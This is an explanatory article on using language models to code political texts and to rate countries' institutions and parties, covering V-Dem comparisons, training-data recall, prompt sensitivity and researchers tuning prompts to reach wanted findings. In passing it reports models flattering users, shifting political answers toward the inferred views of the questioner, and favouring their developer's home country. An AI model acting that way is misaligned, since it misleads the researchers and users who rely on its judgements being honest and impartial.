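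The questionnaire score is also unstable. Debevc and colleagues found that it changed with the language, the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models gave more answers typical of Democrats when the questioner appeared to be a Democrat, and fewer when the questioner appeared to be a Republican. A coding prompt that opens with "You're an expert political scientist" may suggest another kind of questioner, so even an accurate measure of a model's leaning on a questionnaire may not describe its leaning when it codes texts.

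## What happens when models rate countries and parties from memory?

When a model answers from memory, researchers have no text to check its answers against, so they usually compare them with experts' ratings. The main test case is V-Dem's ratings of political institutions.

### How V-Dem produces a score

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for every question, country and year. About 85% are academics, according to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). With some exceptions, at least three in five must be nationals or permanent residents of the country, which helps avoid a Western or Northern bias.

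One question asks whether people are free from political killings. The answers run from 0, for systematic killings that top leaders typically approve, to 4, for none at all. A 2 means that killings happen "occasionally" and a 3 that there are "a few isolated cases". Experts can easily draw that line in different places, so Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, treat an answer as the result of two steps:

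perceived level = true level + the expert's error

answer = the category whose cut-offs, for that expert, lie on either side of the perceived level

Two experts can perceive the same level in a country, say 0.4 on the underlying scale, and still give different answers. If one switches from answering 2 to answering 3 at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, the first will answer 3 and the second 2. The statistical model estimates each expert's cut-offs and typical error, gives erratic experts less weight, and produces a score with a margin of uncertainty. Most experts rate only one country, so V-Dem also asks some of them to rate other countries or short invented cases, which helps put everyone on a common scale.

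### Scores from a country's name

Weidmann and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answer V-Dem's questions for 171 countries in 2023. Each prompt contained a question, its possible answers and a request for one country's score. The preprint covered 54 indicators and the published version 53. The exercise cost less than €150, while human coders would probably have cost tens of thousands of euros.

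GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with the experts' scores, and Llama's had an average of 0.50. Each correlation covers the indicators for a single country, so it shows whether a model gave higher scores to the institutions that the experts rated higher, but not whether it ranked the countries correctly. A coder who gave every country the world average on each indicator would probably also get a positive correlation in most countries, because some indicators have high scores almost everywhere.

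A correlation also ignores any constant gap between two sets of scores, and here the gaps were large. GPT-4o scored countries 0.28 points lower than the experts on average, and it scored about 80% of countries too low. Llama scored them 0.50 points higher on average, and it scored 97% too high. Llama's average gap is as large as if it had moved half of each country's scores up by one category.

Weidmann and colleagues call these tendencies "attitudes". They resemble the differences between strict and lenient experts, which V-Dem's statistical model can correct, but each language model's strictness varied. Both language models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed with one another, and moved away from them in opposite directions where the experts disagreed. In their preprint, Weidmann and colleagues use a regression to show that experts disagree more about poorer and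 less democratic countries, and they note that other work has found language models' knowledge of non-Western regions to be weaker.

The limits of the scale may explain part of Llama's pattern. If the experts give Denmark the top score on a question, even a lenient coder can't score it higher. This limit doesn't explain GPT-4o's pattern, because GPT-4o had plenty of room to score Denmark too low.

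The researchers also looked at eight indicators in El Salvador and Niger, two countries where the models did badly. GPT-4o was closer to the experts on El Salvador and Llama was closer on Niger. The errors were no smaller for easily observed facts, such as whether the state bans parties, than for questions such as how far political power depends on wealth. At least in these two countries, then, the main problem doesn't seem to be a lack of information about things that are hard to observe.

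GPT-4o's low scores for Niger may partly reflect the prompt, which asked only for the score "in 2023" and didn't say how to treat changes during the year. The army seized power there in late July 2023. When conditions change during a year, V-Dem averages the scores, weighted by the number of days each applied, as Coppedge and colleagues explain. A model that scored Niger as it was under military rule would have scored it too low for the whole year, even if its information was accurate.

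### Why averaging the two models worked

When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the two models' scores, the gap with the experts shrank to about 0.1 points (the average of −0.28 and +0.50 is +0.11) and no longer grew with expert disagreement. Averaging worked only because the two models happened to err in opposite directions, and the researchers acknowledge that a team would need to measure how each model tends to err before combining them.

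Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the task with three newer models: GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model; Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model; and JEV, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer on a list the user supplies, instead of writing text.

| Coder | Average correlation with V-Dem | Average gap | Exact matches, all scores | Exact matches, scores that changed from 2022 |
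|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4o and Llama, averaged | 0.64 | +0.11 | – | – |

(Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated the figures for the two older models, so GPT-4o's correlation differs slightly from the published one.)

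Four of the five models score countries lower than the experts do. Averaging those four gives a gap of about −0.18, twice as large as GPT-6 Luna's. Only Llama scores countries too high, so the success of the original average looks like luck in the choice of models. Averaging brought the overall level closer to the experts' but added little information about which institutions are stronger or weaker, since the correlation rose only from 0.63 for GPT-4o alone to 0.64.

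The same remedy, combining models, would have failed for press freedom because the models all tended to err in the same direction. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, had six models answer the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index for 180 countries. Every model scored most countries lower than the index did, with the share ranging from 71% for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT.

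In that study the gaps were largest in the countries with the freest press. Loaiza and colleagues suggest this is because journalists in free countries publish more criticism of their governments, which ends up in the training data. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because countries at the top of one imperfect set of scores tend to be lower in another. Still, the pattern is roughly the reverse of the V-Dem result, so a correction that works for one index could make scores less accurate for another. Five of the six models also favoured the country where their developer is based. DeepSeek scored China nearly 20 points above the index on a 100-point scale.

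### What the newer models add

The newer models are only slightly better at reproducing V-Dem's scores. GPT-6 Luna's scores correlate with V-Dem's as strongly as GPT-4o's do, although their overall level is closer to the experts'. Denney and DiGiuseppe did not test the most capable models of 2026, and they ran GPT-6 Luna and Qwen with reasoning switched off, so a more capable model or one with reasoning switched on might do better.

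Some of the shortfall comes from forcing each answer into a single category. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, raised JEV's correlation from 0.68 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.59 to 0.67. With this method, a model that gives 2 and 3 a probability of 50% each returns 2.5.

GPT-6 Luna's probabilities would be a poor guide to which scores need checking. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.91, but they matched V-Dem's only 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement with V-Dem.

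### Have the models already read the answers?

A model's ratings can match V-Dem's because the model learned about a country from news and scholarship, much as an expert might, or because its training text included V-Dem's scores. In the second case, the match is weak evidence of how well the model would rate a new country, year or question.

Weidmann and colleagues guarded against this by using version 14 of the dataset, which V-Dem published after both models' training data ended, and they say this rules out contamination. Denney and DiGiuseppe used the same version, but their three newer models came after its release and may have an unfair advantage over the older ones. TypeSafe says it trains JEV only on synthetic data, but text written by another model can pass on what that model learned.

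Even the 2025 precaution is weaker than it looks, because most V-Dem scores stay the same from one year to the next. Only 877 of the 9,041 scores changed between 2022 and 2023, so a model that had memorised the 2022 scores could get about 90% of the 2023 scores right without any data from 2023. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since experts can revise their past ratings and scores may differ between versions, according to V-Dem's *Download the data*.

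No model came close to 90%, so none had simply memorised the dataset. The scores that changed are a more direct test of whether the newer models had learned the 2023 figures, because memorising old scores would not help a model match them. The newer models matched 35% to 38% of these scores, and GPT-4o, which could not have read version 14, matched 36%. The newer models therefore show no sign of having gained from version 14's release, although GPT-6 Luna and Qwen might have done worse without it.

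This comparison can't detect whether a model has learned V-Dem's conclusion about a country without learning the score. That can happen because journalists and scholars often repeat V-Dem's conclusions. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes agreement with V-Dem as agreement with an expert consensus that was probably in the models' training data, rather than as independent accuracy.

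### Placing parties by name

Models can also rate political parties from memory. In a task designed by Di Leo and colleagues, a model gets the names and countries of two European parties and says which was more right-wing in a given year. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated all 347,801 comparisons, which cover nine European election years from 1979 to 2019. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning paired comparisons into a scale, then gives each party a position so that:

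probability that A is chosen as more right-wing = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two parties' positions. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A is one unit further right, it is about 73%.

Denney and DiGiuseppe compared these positions with expert placements, mainly from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. The average correlation over eight election years was 0.88 for JEV, 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.76 for Qwen, compared with 0.77 for GPT-3.5 in the original study. Agreement with scores based on party manifestos was much lower, between 0.45 and 0.62 for JEV depending on the year. Di Leo and colleagues attribute this to how researchers calculate manifesto scores. The lower agreement would also be expected if the models, like the experts, relied on parties' reputations.

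Recall is a problem here as well, because the expert placements were public before the newer models were released. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested for it by comparing parties that experts had placed in a given year's survey with parties they had not. A model that recalls the placements should do better on the parties in the survey. They checked both groups against manifesto scores, because the other parties had no expert placements. JEV's correlation with these scores was 0.62 for parties in the survey and 0.47 for the rest.

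Recall would produce that pattern, but there is another possible explanation. Of the 966 cases without an expert placement, 774 came from countries that the survey didn't cover that year. If JEV had learned less about politics in those countries, it would show the same gap without having seen any placements. Restricting the test to the other 192 cases might not rule this out, because surveys tend to leave out small parties, and there is also less to learn about them.

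### Are the experts themselves biased?

Matching expert ratings is a sensible goal for a model only if the ratings are accurate. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) examined objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Expert ratings show a clearer decline. They consider whether experts have become more pessimistic, or whether leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways. They accept that only subjective judgement might detect a major decline, but say that existing evidence doesn't justify claiming there is one. Daniel Treisman also argued that psychological biases may affect the ratings.

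Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) reply in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that there is a trade-off between covering the whole concept of democracy and avoiding bias. Election results are easy to verify, but they don't show whether judges are afraid to rule against the government. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* takes a middle position. Its estimates from observable indicators suggest that the average level of democracy has stayed the same or declined modestly.

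Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about global democracy makes experts more pessimistic about their own countries. About half of the 334 V-Dem experts answered a question on global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those who answered the global question first rated their own country 0.31 on average and the others 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thinking about global democracy first did, however, significantly lower experts' average rating of local restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63.

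Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism is unlikely to explain the recorded decline. Their experiment is useful evidence, but it doesn't exclude a modest bias. The 95% confidence interval for democracy runs from −0.11 to +0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. A single survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of reading about democratic decline. Several of the researchers work on V-Dem, though they registered most of their analyses in advance.

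Models can't easily settle this dispute. The ratings by GPT-4o and Llama cover only 2023, so they can't show whether experts became gloomier over time. A model could also rate 2013, but its training text would include a later decade of articles about democratic decline. If pessimism about democracy has influenced the experts, it has probably influenced the model too.

V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores, so a critic can't check their reasons any more easily than a model's. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose that models instead gather background information with references for each country, year and indicator, for the experts to verify. Critics would then have sources to check, which neither the experts' nor the models' scores now provide.

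## How much do the prompt and the choice of model decide the finding?

Researchers who use a model to code texts have to choose the model, word the prompt, fix settings such as temperature and decide how to turn the model's answer into a label. Together, these choices make up a configuration. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) say in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* that in most applied studies, researchers choose a configuration based on convention, informal advice or available resources, and don't report how other choices would have changed the measurements.

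### Three effects of a prompt

Paraphrase noise is variation in labels between prompts that mean the same thing. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of one instruction and had two models sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for: a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. GPT-4o mini labelled 80.8% correctly with the best wording and 54.6% with the worst. The best told the model to "examine the meaning of the question" and identify the type of answer the question expects. The worst asked what kind of answer the person asking the question expects. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling can't explain these gaps.

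Neither wording defines "entity" or "description", so both leave the boundary between the two terms to the model. A prompt with a full codebook might reduce the noise.

Liu calls the stability of labels across equivalent prompts inter-prompt reliability, and measures it as the share of texts that two prompts label the same way, averaged over all pairs of prompts. Labels seemed much more stable on a second task, rating the truth of 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale, and Liu suggests that factual knowledge keeps the models steady. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because Liu's formula for graded labels gives partial credit when two prompts choose nearby grades. Two prompts that picked grades at random would score about 0.61, while two that picked question types at random would score only about 0.17.

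A framing effect occurs when the prompt changes what a category means. The role assigned to the model, the names of the labels and the description of the study can all do this. The prompt that Nakamura and colleagues built for United Nations speeches links the security frame with permanent members of the Security Council. This could lead a model to interpret "climate security" as the kind of thing great powers talk about, and to exclude an island's warning about rising seas from the category. In measured cases, party names and borrowed definitions of hate speech have already shifted the labels models assign in a predictable direction.

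Camuffo and colleagues found that changing a concept's wording, the context, the prompt's phrasing or the model shifted labels of business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. That range covers all four kinds of change, so we can't tell from it how much framing contributed.

Taking a majority vote across prompts helps to distinguish framing from paraphrase noise. If different wordings cause different mistakes, many of them will cancel out. Liu found that a vote among ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and reduced the variation in agreement by 90%. Part of that stability is automatic, because two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share about half their members. A vote won't remove a framing effect if all ten prompts contain the same misleading description.

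The third effect arises when researchers choose among prompts after seeing the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether tweets that mention Donald Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. Four wordings of the prompt show no clear difference, but a fifth shows a significant one. If the researcher publishes only the fifth, readers will see a reasonable prompt and a significant result but won't know about the other four.

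Camuffo and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps changing an analysis until the result is statistically significant. A researcher can do it without intending to deceive, by revising the prompt while the results look odd and stopping once they look sensible, which usually means once they match expectations. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried.

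### How often does the finding change?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of prompt and model leads to a wrong conclusion. The title refers to p-hacking. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets of manifestos, tweets, news articles, survey answers and other texts. For each task, 18 models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts, producing 13 million labels in all.

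The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos do. They ran each comparison once with the reference labels and once with the labels from each configuration. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the reference labels did not, produced none where the reference labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

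Baumann and colleagues define risk as the probability of a wrong conclusion when a researcher picks at random from the reasonable configurations. They calculate it as:

risk = (rate of false differences + rate of missed differences + rate of reversed differences) ÷ 2

The first rate covers hypotheses where the reference labels show no significant difference, and the other two cover hypotheses where they show one. Dividing by two gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

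| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time, which is hardly better than random labels. The smallest models made different mistakes, though. Random labels hide almost every real difference, while Llama 3.2 1B also produced many false differences.

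The size of an effect was even less reliable than its direction. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correct findings came within 10% of the reference estimate.

The risk varied widely by task. With GPT-4o, it was 2% for detecting humour, 14% for the economic position of sentences in British manifestos and 49% for the ideology of news articles. For certain models, it was above 65% on some tasks that involved ideology or framing. In labelling the ideology of tweets, the risk was 28% with Qwen2.5-32B and 66% with Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size. The dataset has objectively correct labels for these tweets, so disagreement among human coders can't explain the gap.

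High accuracy generally reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't eliminate it. In one task, a configuration with an F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk. Some models also led to more wrong conclusions than a simulated coder with the same F1 that made its errors at random, a pattern that differential error would produce.

### How bad is a risk of 31%?

Many of the wrong conclusions involved p-values close to 0.05, the conventional threshold below which a difference counts as significant. If the reference labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, this counts as a missed difference, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Where the reference labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the rate of false differences approached 70%.

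Baumann and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the two estimates differed significantly. The estimates did differ in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the rest, the two estimates may have fallen on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing much. A headline that contradicts the original study would still be wrong in those cases, but a reader who looked at the estimates and their margins of error might not be misled.

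The choice of texts and hypotheses also affects the figure. The researchers removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which made the tasks easier than ordinary coding. But just over half of the hypotheses compare texts with and without some keyword, and such comparisons may be less typical of published research than those between parties or between men and women.

We also have no equivalent of the 31% for human coders. The study treats the human labels as correct, but a second team of coders using the same codebook would label some texts differently, and that would change some findings. Without knowing how many, we can't say how much of the risk is specific to language models.

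Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between a task's risk and how well its human coders agreed, and they warn researchers not to treat high agreement as a sign that a task is safe to automate. This surprising result deserves less weight than they give it. After they removed the disputed texts, only five tasks had a known alpha below 1, so their test could easily have missed a real relationship. Nakamura and colleagues, who kept the disputed texts, found that models disagree on the same texts that people disagree on.

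### Getting a wanted result

Risk applies to a researcher who picks one configuration without looking at the results. For a researcher who looks at the results before choosing, Baumann and colleagues also define feasibility, the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration leads to a particular wrong conclusion.

At least one configuration produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed none. For hypotheses where the labels did show a difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. At least one configuration also gave the right conclusion for more than 96% of hypotheses of either kind, so a researcher could usually support whichever answer they preferred. Even among only the seven best models, at least one configuration created a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hid a real one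 for 68.1%.

Baumann and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with these figures. In their regression predicting wrong conclusions, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Yet they also write that a few paraphrases can make almost anything look significant.

The two results measure different things. The regression estimates whether one kind of prompt leads to more wrong conclusions than another on average, across all the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher needs only a prompt that gives the wanted answer for the hypothesis being tested, even if that kind of prompt is no worse on average.

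Suppose each of five prompts has a 26% chance of producing a false difference, GPT-4o's average rate, and their errors are independent. The choice of prompt then explains none of the variation in risk, because all five are equally risky. But a researcher who tries all five has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.74⁵) of getting a false difference from at least one.

The errors overlap, so a search finds false differences for fewer hypotheses than this calculation suggests. With seven models and at least five prompts for each, independent errors at that rate would make a false difference almost certain for every hypothesis, but the actual search found one for 69.7%. For the other 30%, the best models' labels showed no significant difference under any prompt, matching the reference labels.

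The regression was also a poor test of wording. The only features of the prompt it included were whether it contained worked examples and whether it was short or detailed. Label accuracy was a separate predictor, so if a badly worded prompt did harm by lowering accuracy, the regression would not count that harm as an effect of the prompt. F1 differed by more than 10 points on average between a model's best and worst prompts. All the predictors together explained only about 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions.

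The claim about a handful of paraphrases also needs qualifying, because the 94.4% comes from a search over 18 models as well as several prompts. Some of those models were so small that a reviewer might object to them. Someone who used one good model and changed only the wording would succeed less often.

A larger dataset doesn't protect against any of this. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the variation that comes from the prompt, the model and the temperature, and that they become more misleading as the data grow. If a model labels 40% of 1,000 speeches hostile, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 speeches it shrinks to about 0.3. If an equally good prompt would have given 44%, the larger study is still subject to that 4-point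 difference, even though it looks more precise.

### Choices that depend on one another

Advice on prompts usually consists of general rules, such as including examples, assigning the model a role or asking it to reason before answering. McLaren and colleagues tested rules like these with six open models on four political science tasks, whose texts included parliamentary speeches, newspaper extracts and committee debates. They used the same prompt templates and hardware for every model. They also compared different model sizes within three model families, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

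Their main finding is that interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another, were larger than average effects. If worked examples raise one model's F1 by 0.05 and lower another's by 0.05, their average effect is zero, but anyone who uses either model will see a difference. This may partly explain why examples seemed to matter so little in Baumann and colleagues' regression, which didn't allow the effect of a prompt to vary by model or task.

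Assigning a role helped in some combinations and hurt in others, as did asking for step-by-step reasoning. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that changing the role has little effect. Both findings can be true if the gains and losses from assigning a role roughly cancel out, though the studies also used different models and tasks.

No model was best on all four tasks, and medium-sized models often matched or beat the largest in their family. Risk also levels off as models get larger. Llama's risk fell by 13.6 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 points between 8 billion and 70 billion. Qwen2.5's risk was practically the same at 32 billion and 72 billion.

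McLaren and colleagues measured how well the labels matched human coding, but did not test whether a study's conclusions would change. Their results are still a good reason to distrust a prompt that researchers on another project recommend, since it may have worked for them because of their model or texts.

### Published studies coded again

The hypotheses in Baumann and colleagues' study were realistic, but the original researchers had not tested most of them. Yang (2025) summarises a project with Wang, Zhou and Xu that had language models relabel the data from 14 articles in leading political science journals, then repeated the original statistical analyses. According to online notes on the paper, titled *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, the project used 15 models and produced more than 300 million labels.

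In *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, the new labels changed a study's conclusion 37% of the time, meaning that the estimate had a different sign or a different result on the significance test. The prompts and data were identical, so the differences between models' estimates came from the models. In some cases, one model's labels gave a strongly negative effect and another's gave a strongly positive one.

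On average, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean. This ratio can be large because the estimates are far apart or because their mean is close to zero, as it will be if some models give positive estimates and others negative ones. It is therefore better evidence of disagreement about direction than of how far apart the estimates were.

Some of the original labels came from human coders and others from supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples. When a language model changed the conclusion, the original labels might have been wrong. Journals also tend to publish significant results. If most of the 14 findings were significant, even random errors in the new labels would have made some of them insignificant by weakening the measured relationship.

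Random errors would not explain the reversals, which are unsurprising given how little the models agreed. Alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the language models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of language models. Agreement was higher when a text stated the answer than when the coder had to infer it. Yang reports that the format of the prompt had only a small effect, although it mattered more for small models and for reasoning models. For a researcher with limited time, this suggests trying a second model before a second prompt layout.

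### Have newer models reduced the problem?

Every model that Baumann and colleagues tested dates from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated their study with the leading models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer plain mistakes, which should reduce the risk on easy tasks, but they can still disagree with one another.

Two models that each answer 85% of questions correctly can still disagree on 30% of them if they get different questions wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that the best models had similar scores on two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, yet pairs of them gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. When the researchers used different models to label the data for published studies in education and political science, the estimated effect of a treatment changed by more than 80%, and in some cases it changed sign.

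*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* describes a similar problem in economics. Many economists use models to rate how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then use the ratings to study wages or employment. The paper reports that three frontier models, given the same rubric and tasks, produced average ratings that differed by a factor of 3.6. In an analysis of American counties, one model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative effect, and another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. The second estimate doesn't establish that the true effect is positive, but a paper based on it would have reached a very different conclusion.

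Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (November 2026) still find that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of an estimate. Running the same model again makes much less difference. In three runs on a task about political advertising, Gemma 4's F1 was 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514. They add that even with such stable scores, a few changed labels can still change the finding if they belong to texts with a large influence on the estimate.

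Nakamura and colleagues included newer models, and their results are more encouraging. If recent models disagree mainly on texts that people also disagree about, changing the model is rather like changing the human coder. How much this affects a finding depends on how the ambiguous texts are distributed across the groups being compared. If two parties use equally ambiguous language, a stricter model will lower both parties' hostility totals by about the same amount. If one party's hostility is mostly explicit and the other's is mostly implied, the stricter model will make the second party look less hostile.

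Better models won't necessarily make it harder to get a wanted result by trying many configurations, because each one costs little to run. Baumann and colleagues spent about $520 on all their GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini labels, which covered about 145,000 texts with several prompts each. Suppose a newer model reduces the chance of a false difference from 26% to 10% per configuration, but is cheap enough for a researcher to try 20 configurations instead of five. If the errors were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference would rise from 78% to 88%.

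## Can model coding confirm the theory of the person who asks?

Even a researcher who tries only one prompt can end up with labels that favour their theory. Suppose someone believes that small island states rarely describe climate change as a security threat, and has a model code United Nations speeches to test this. The labels may show the expected pattern because it is in the speeches, but the pattern could also arise in four other ways.

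- **The prompt names the theory.** Researchers often tell a model about their study so that it codes more sensibly, as Ornelas and colleagues did. If that information includes the expected result, the model can use it to decide doubtful texts.
- **The theory is in the training data.** A model that has learned from a famous book, its reviews and its summaries may repeat the book's verdict on a standard case.
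- **The model adapts to the researcher.** Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answer to what the user appears to believe or want, although studies define it differently.
- **The analyst keeps revising.** A researcher can change the prompt or codebook until the results look right. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) calls this PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes".

### Twelve countries and one book

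In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between a strong state and a strong society. They picture a country's history as a path across a chart, with the power of society on one axis and the power of the state on the other. Liberty lasts in a corridor along the middle, where the two grow together. The book describes many of these paths but does not plot them.

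In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Ebrahim Songhori had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-72B score the strength of the state and of society in twelve countries, decade by decade. The models received no historical documents, so they had to rely on recall. For each decade, a model first listed events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state or society. A second prompt contained this list, the scores for earlier decades and a rubric, and asked for both scores on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a state with limited, contested reach gets 3 or 4, and one that administers, polices and taxes effectively gets 7 or 8. The whole project cost about $15.

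Songhori chose countries to represent four types of state from the book:

| Type | Expected place on the chart | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Despotic Leviathan | Above the corridor: the state dominates society | China, Iran |
| Shackled Leviathan | Inside the corridor | Britain, France, India, United States |
| Paper Leviathan, which has a state's institutions but can't enforce its authority | Below the corridor: the state is weak | Colombia, Lebanon, Zambia |
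| Absent Leviathan, which lacks even the institutions | Below the corridor: the state is weak | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia |

The twelfth country, Chile, was expected to leave the corridor at the 1973 coup and return later. Eleven of the twelve countries landed roughly where Songhori, following the book, expected. The exception was Zambia, which ended inside the corridor, at about 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state. Songhori finds this defensible because Zambia has had multiparty elections and peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

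The eleven successes are less impressive than they sound, partly because the corridor has no numerical boundary. Songhori describes a country as inside it when its two scores are close. By that rule the Congo, at about 3.2 on both axes, would be inside. Colombia, at 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, would be borderline, as Songhori acknowledges. Treating both as weak states is reasonable, but a prediction is hard to refute if someone decides case by case what counts as a match.

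An informed person would also make most of the placements without the book. China has a powerful state and a restricted civil society, and Somalia has a weak state. Many theories of politics could accommodate both facts. The scores don't test the book's central claim, that balance produces liberty, because the study has no separate measure of liberty.

### The authors' verdict in the prompt

The scoring prompt instructs the model to place a country in the space of "Acemoglu and Robinson's The Narrow Corridor". It also includes sensible advice, such as to weigh the evidence on both sides and not to assume that a country is heading for any particular part of the chart.

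Songhori prints one complete exchange, for Britain from 1829 to 1838. Claude Opus 4.8 listed events such as the Great Reform Act and the creation of London's Metropolitan Police, and added a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this era as a case of Britain moving within the corridor. Songhori's program pasted both the list and the note into the scoring prompt. The model raised society's score from 6.5 to 7.5 and the state's from 7.5 to 8.0, and explained the change as "balanced growth within the corridor".

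A historian who had never read the book might give similar scores to a decade of reform and new state institutions, so the exchange doesn't prove that the note changed the result. It does show that the model had the authors' verdict in its prompt when it chose the scores. One decade isn't enough to tell how often this happened, but Songhori has released the prompts and responses, so another researcher could count the cases.

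Comparing the scores with V-Dem's ratings does little to settle the question. Both tend to rise over two centuries, which can produce a high correlation by itself, so Songhori treats changes between decades as the fairer test. For society, Claude's changes correlated positively with V-Dem's in eleven of the twelve countries, but for the state, the correlations were within 0.25 of zero in seven of the twelve.

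Songhori attributes the low correlations to a difference in scope. The V-Dem indicator covers only authority over territory, which was already near its maximum even in Iran in the 1880s, while the rubric also covers taxation and administration, which had much further to grow. This is a good reason not to count the low correlations against the models, but it also means the comparison offers almost no support for their state scores. The mismatch suggests that Claude was not simply repeating this V-Dem indicator, although it could still have been repeating the book.

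The four models agreed moderately on the changes from decade to decade. Alpha was 0.68 for the state. For society, the overall alpha is 0.70 in the paper's text but 0.66 in its table, and only the first figure meets the 0.67 that the paper cites as the lower limit for tentative conclusions. Even a much higher alpha would not rule out the possibility that the models were recalling the book, because all four probably learned about it in training and the prompts named it.

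Songhori acknowledges most of these problems and describes the paper as a proof of concept. Besides noting that the models had probably learned from V-Dem, Songhori warns that they may share biases, and that one early mistake can affect every later score because each prompt includes the earlier scores.

### Tests that could separate measurement from recall

In Wang and Song's experiment with famous names, GPT-5.6 Luna filled gaps in a text with facts about a celebrity. It supplied the celebrity's occupation 31 percentage points more often than for an invented name if the celebrity had received sustained public attention, but only 7 points more often if the attention had lasted a month. If the same pattern holds for countries, models will rely on memory most for a theory's best-known cases, so those cases would need the most care.

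Wang and Song also added a warning to the instructions that they would check the labels against expert labels and remove inaccurate annotators. This raised the overall gap for occupations from 17.0 to 25.7 points. Telling a model that someone will compare its country scores with those from V-Dem might likewise lead it to recall V-Dem's scores.

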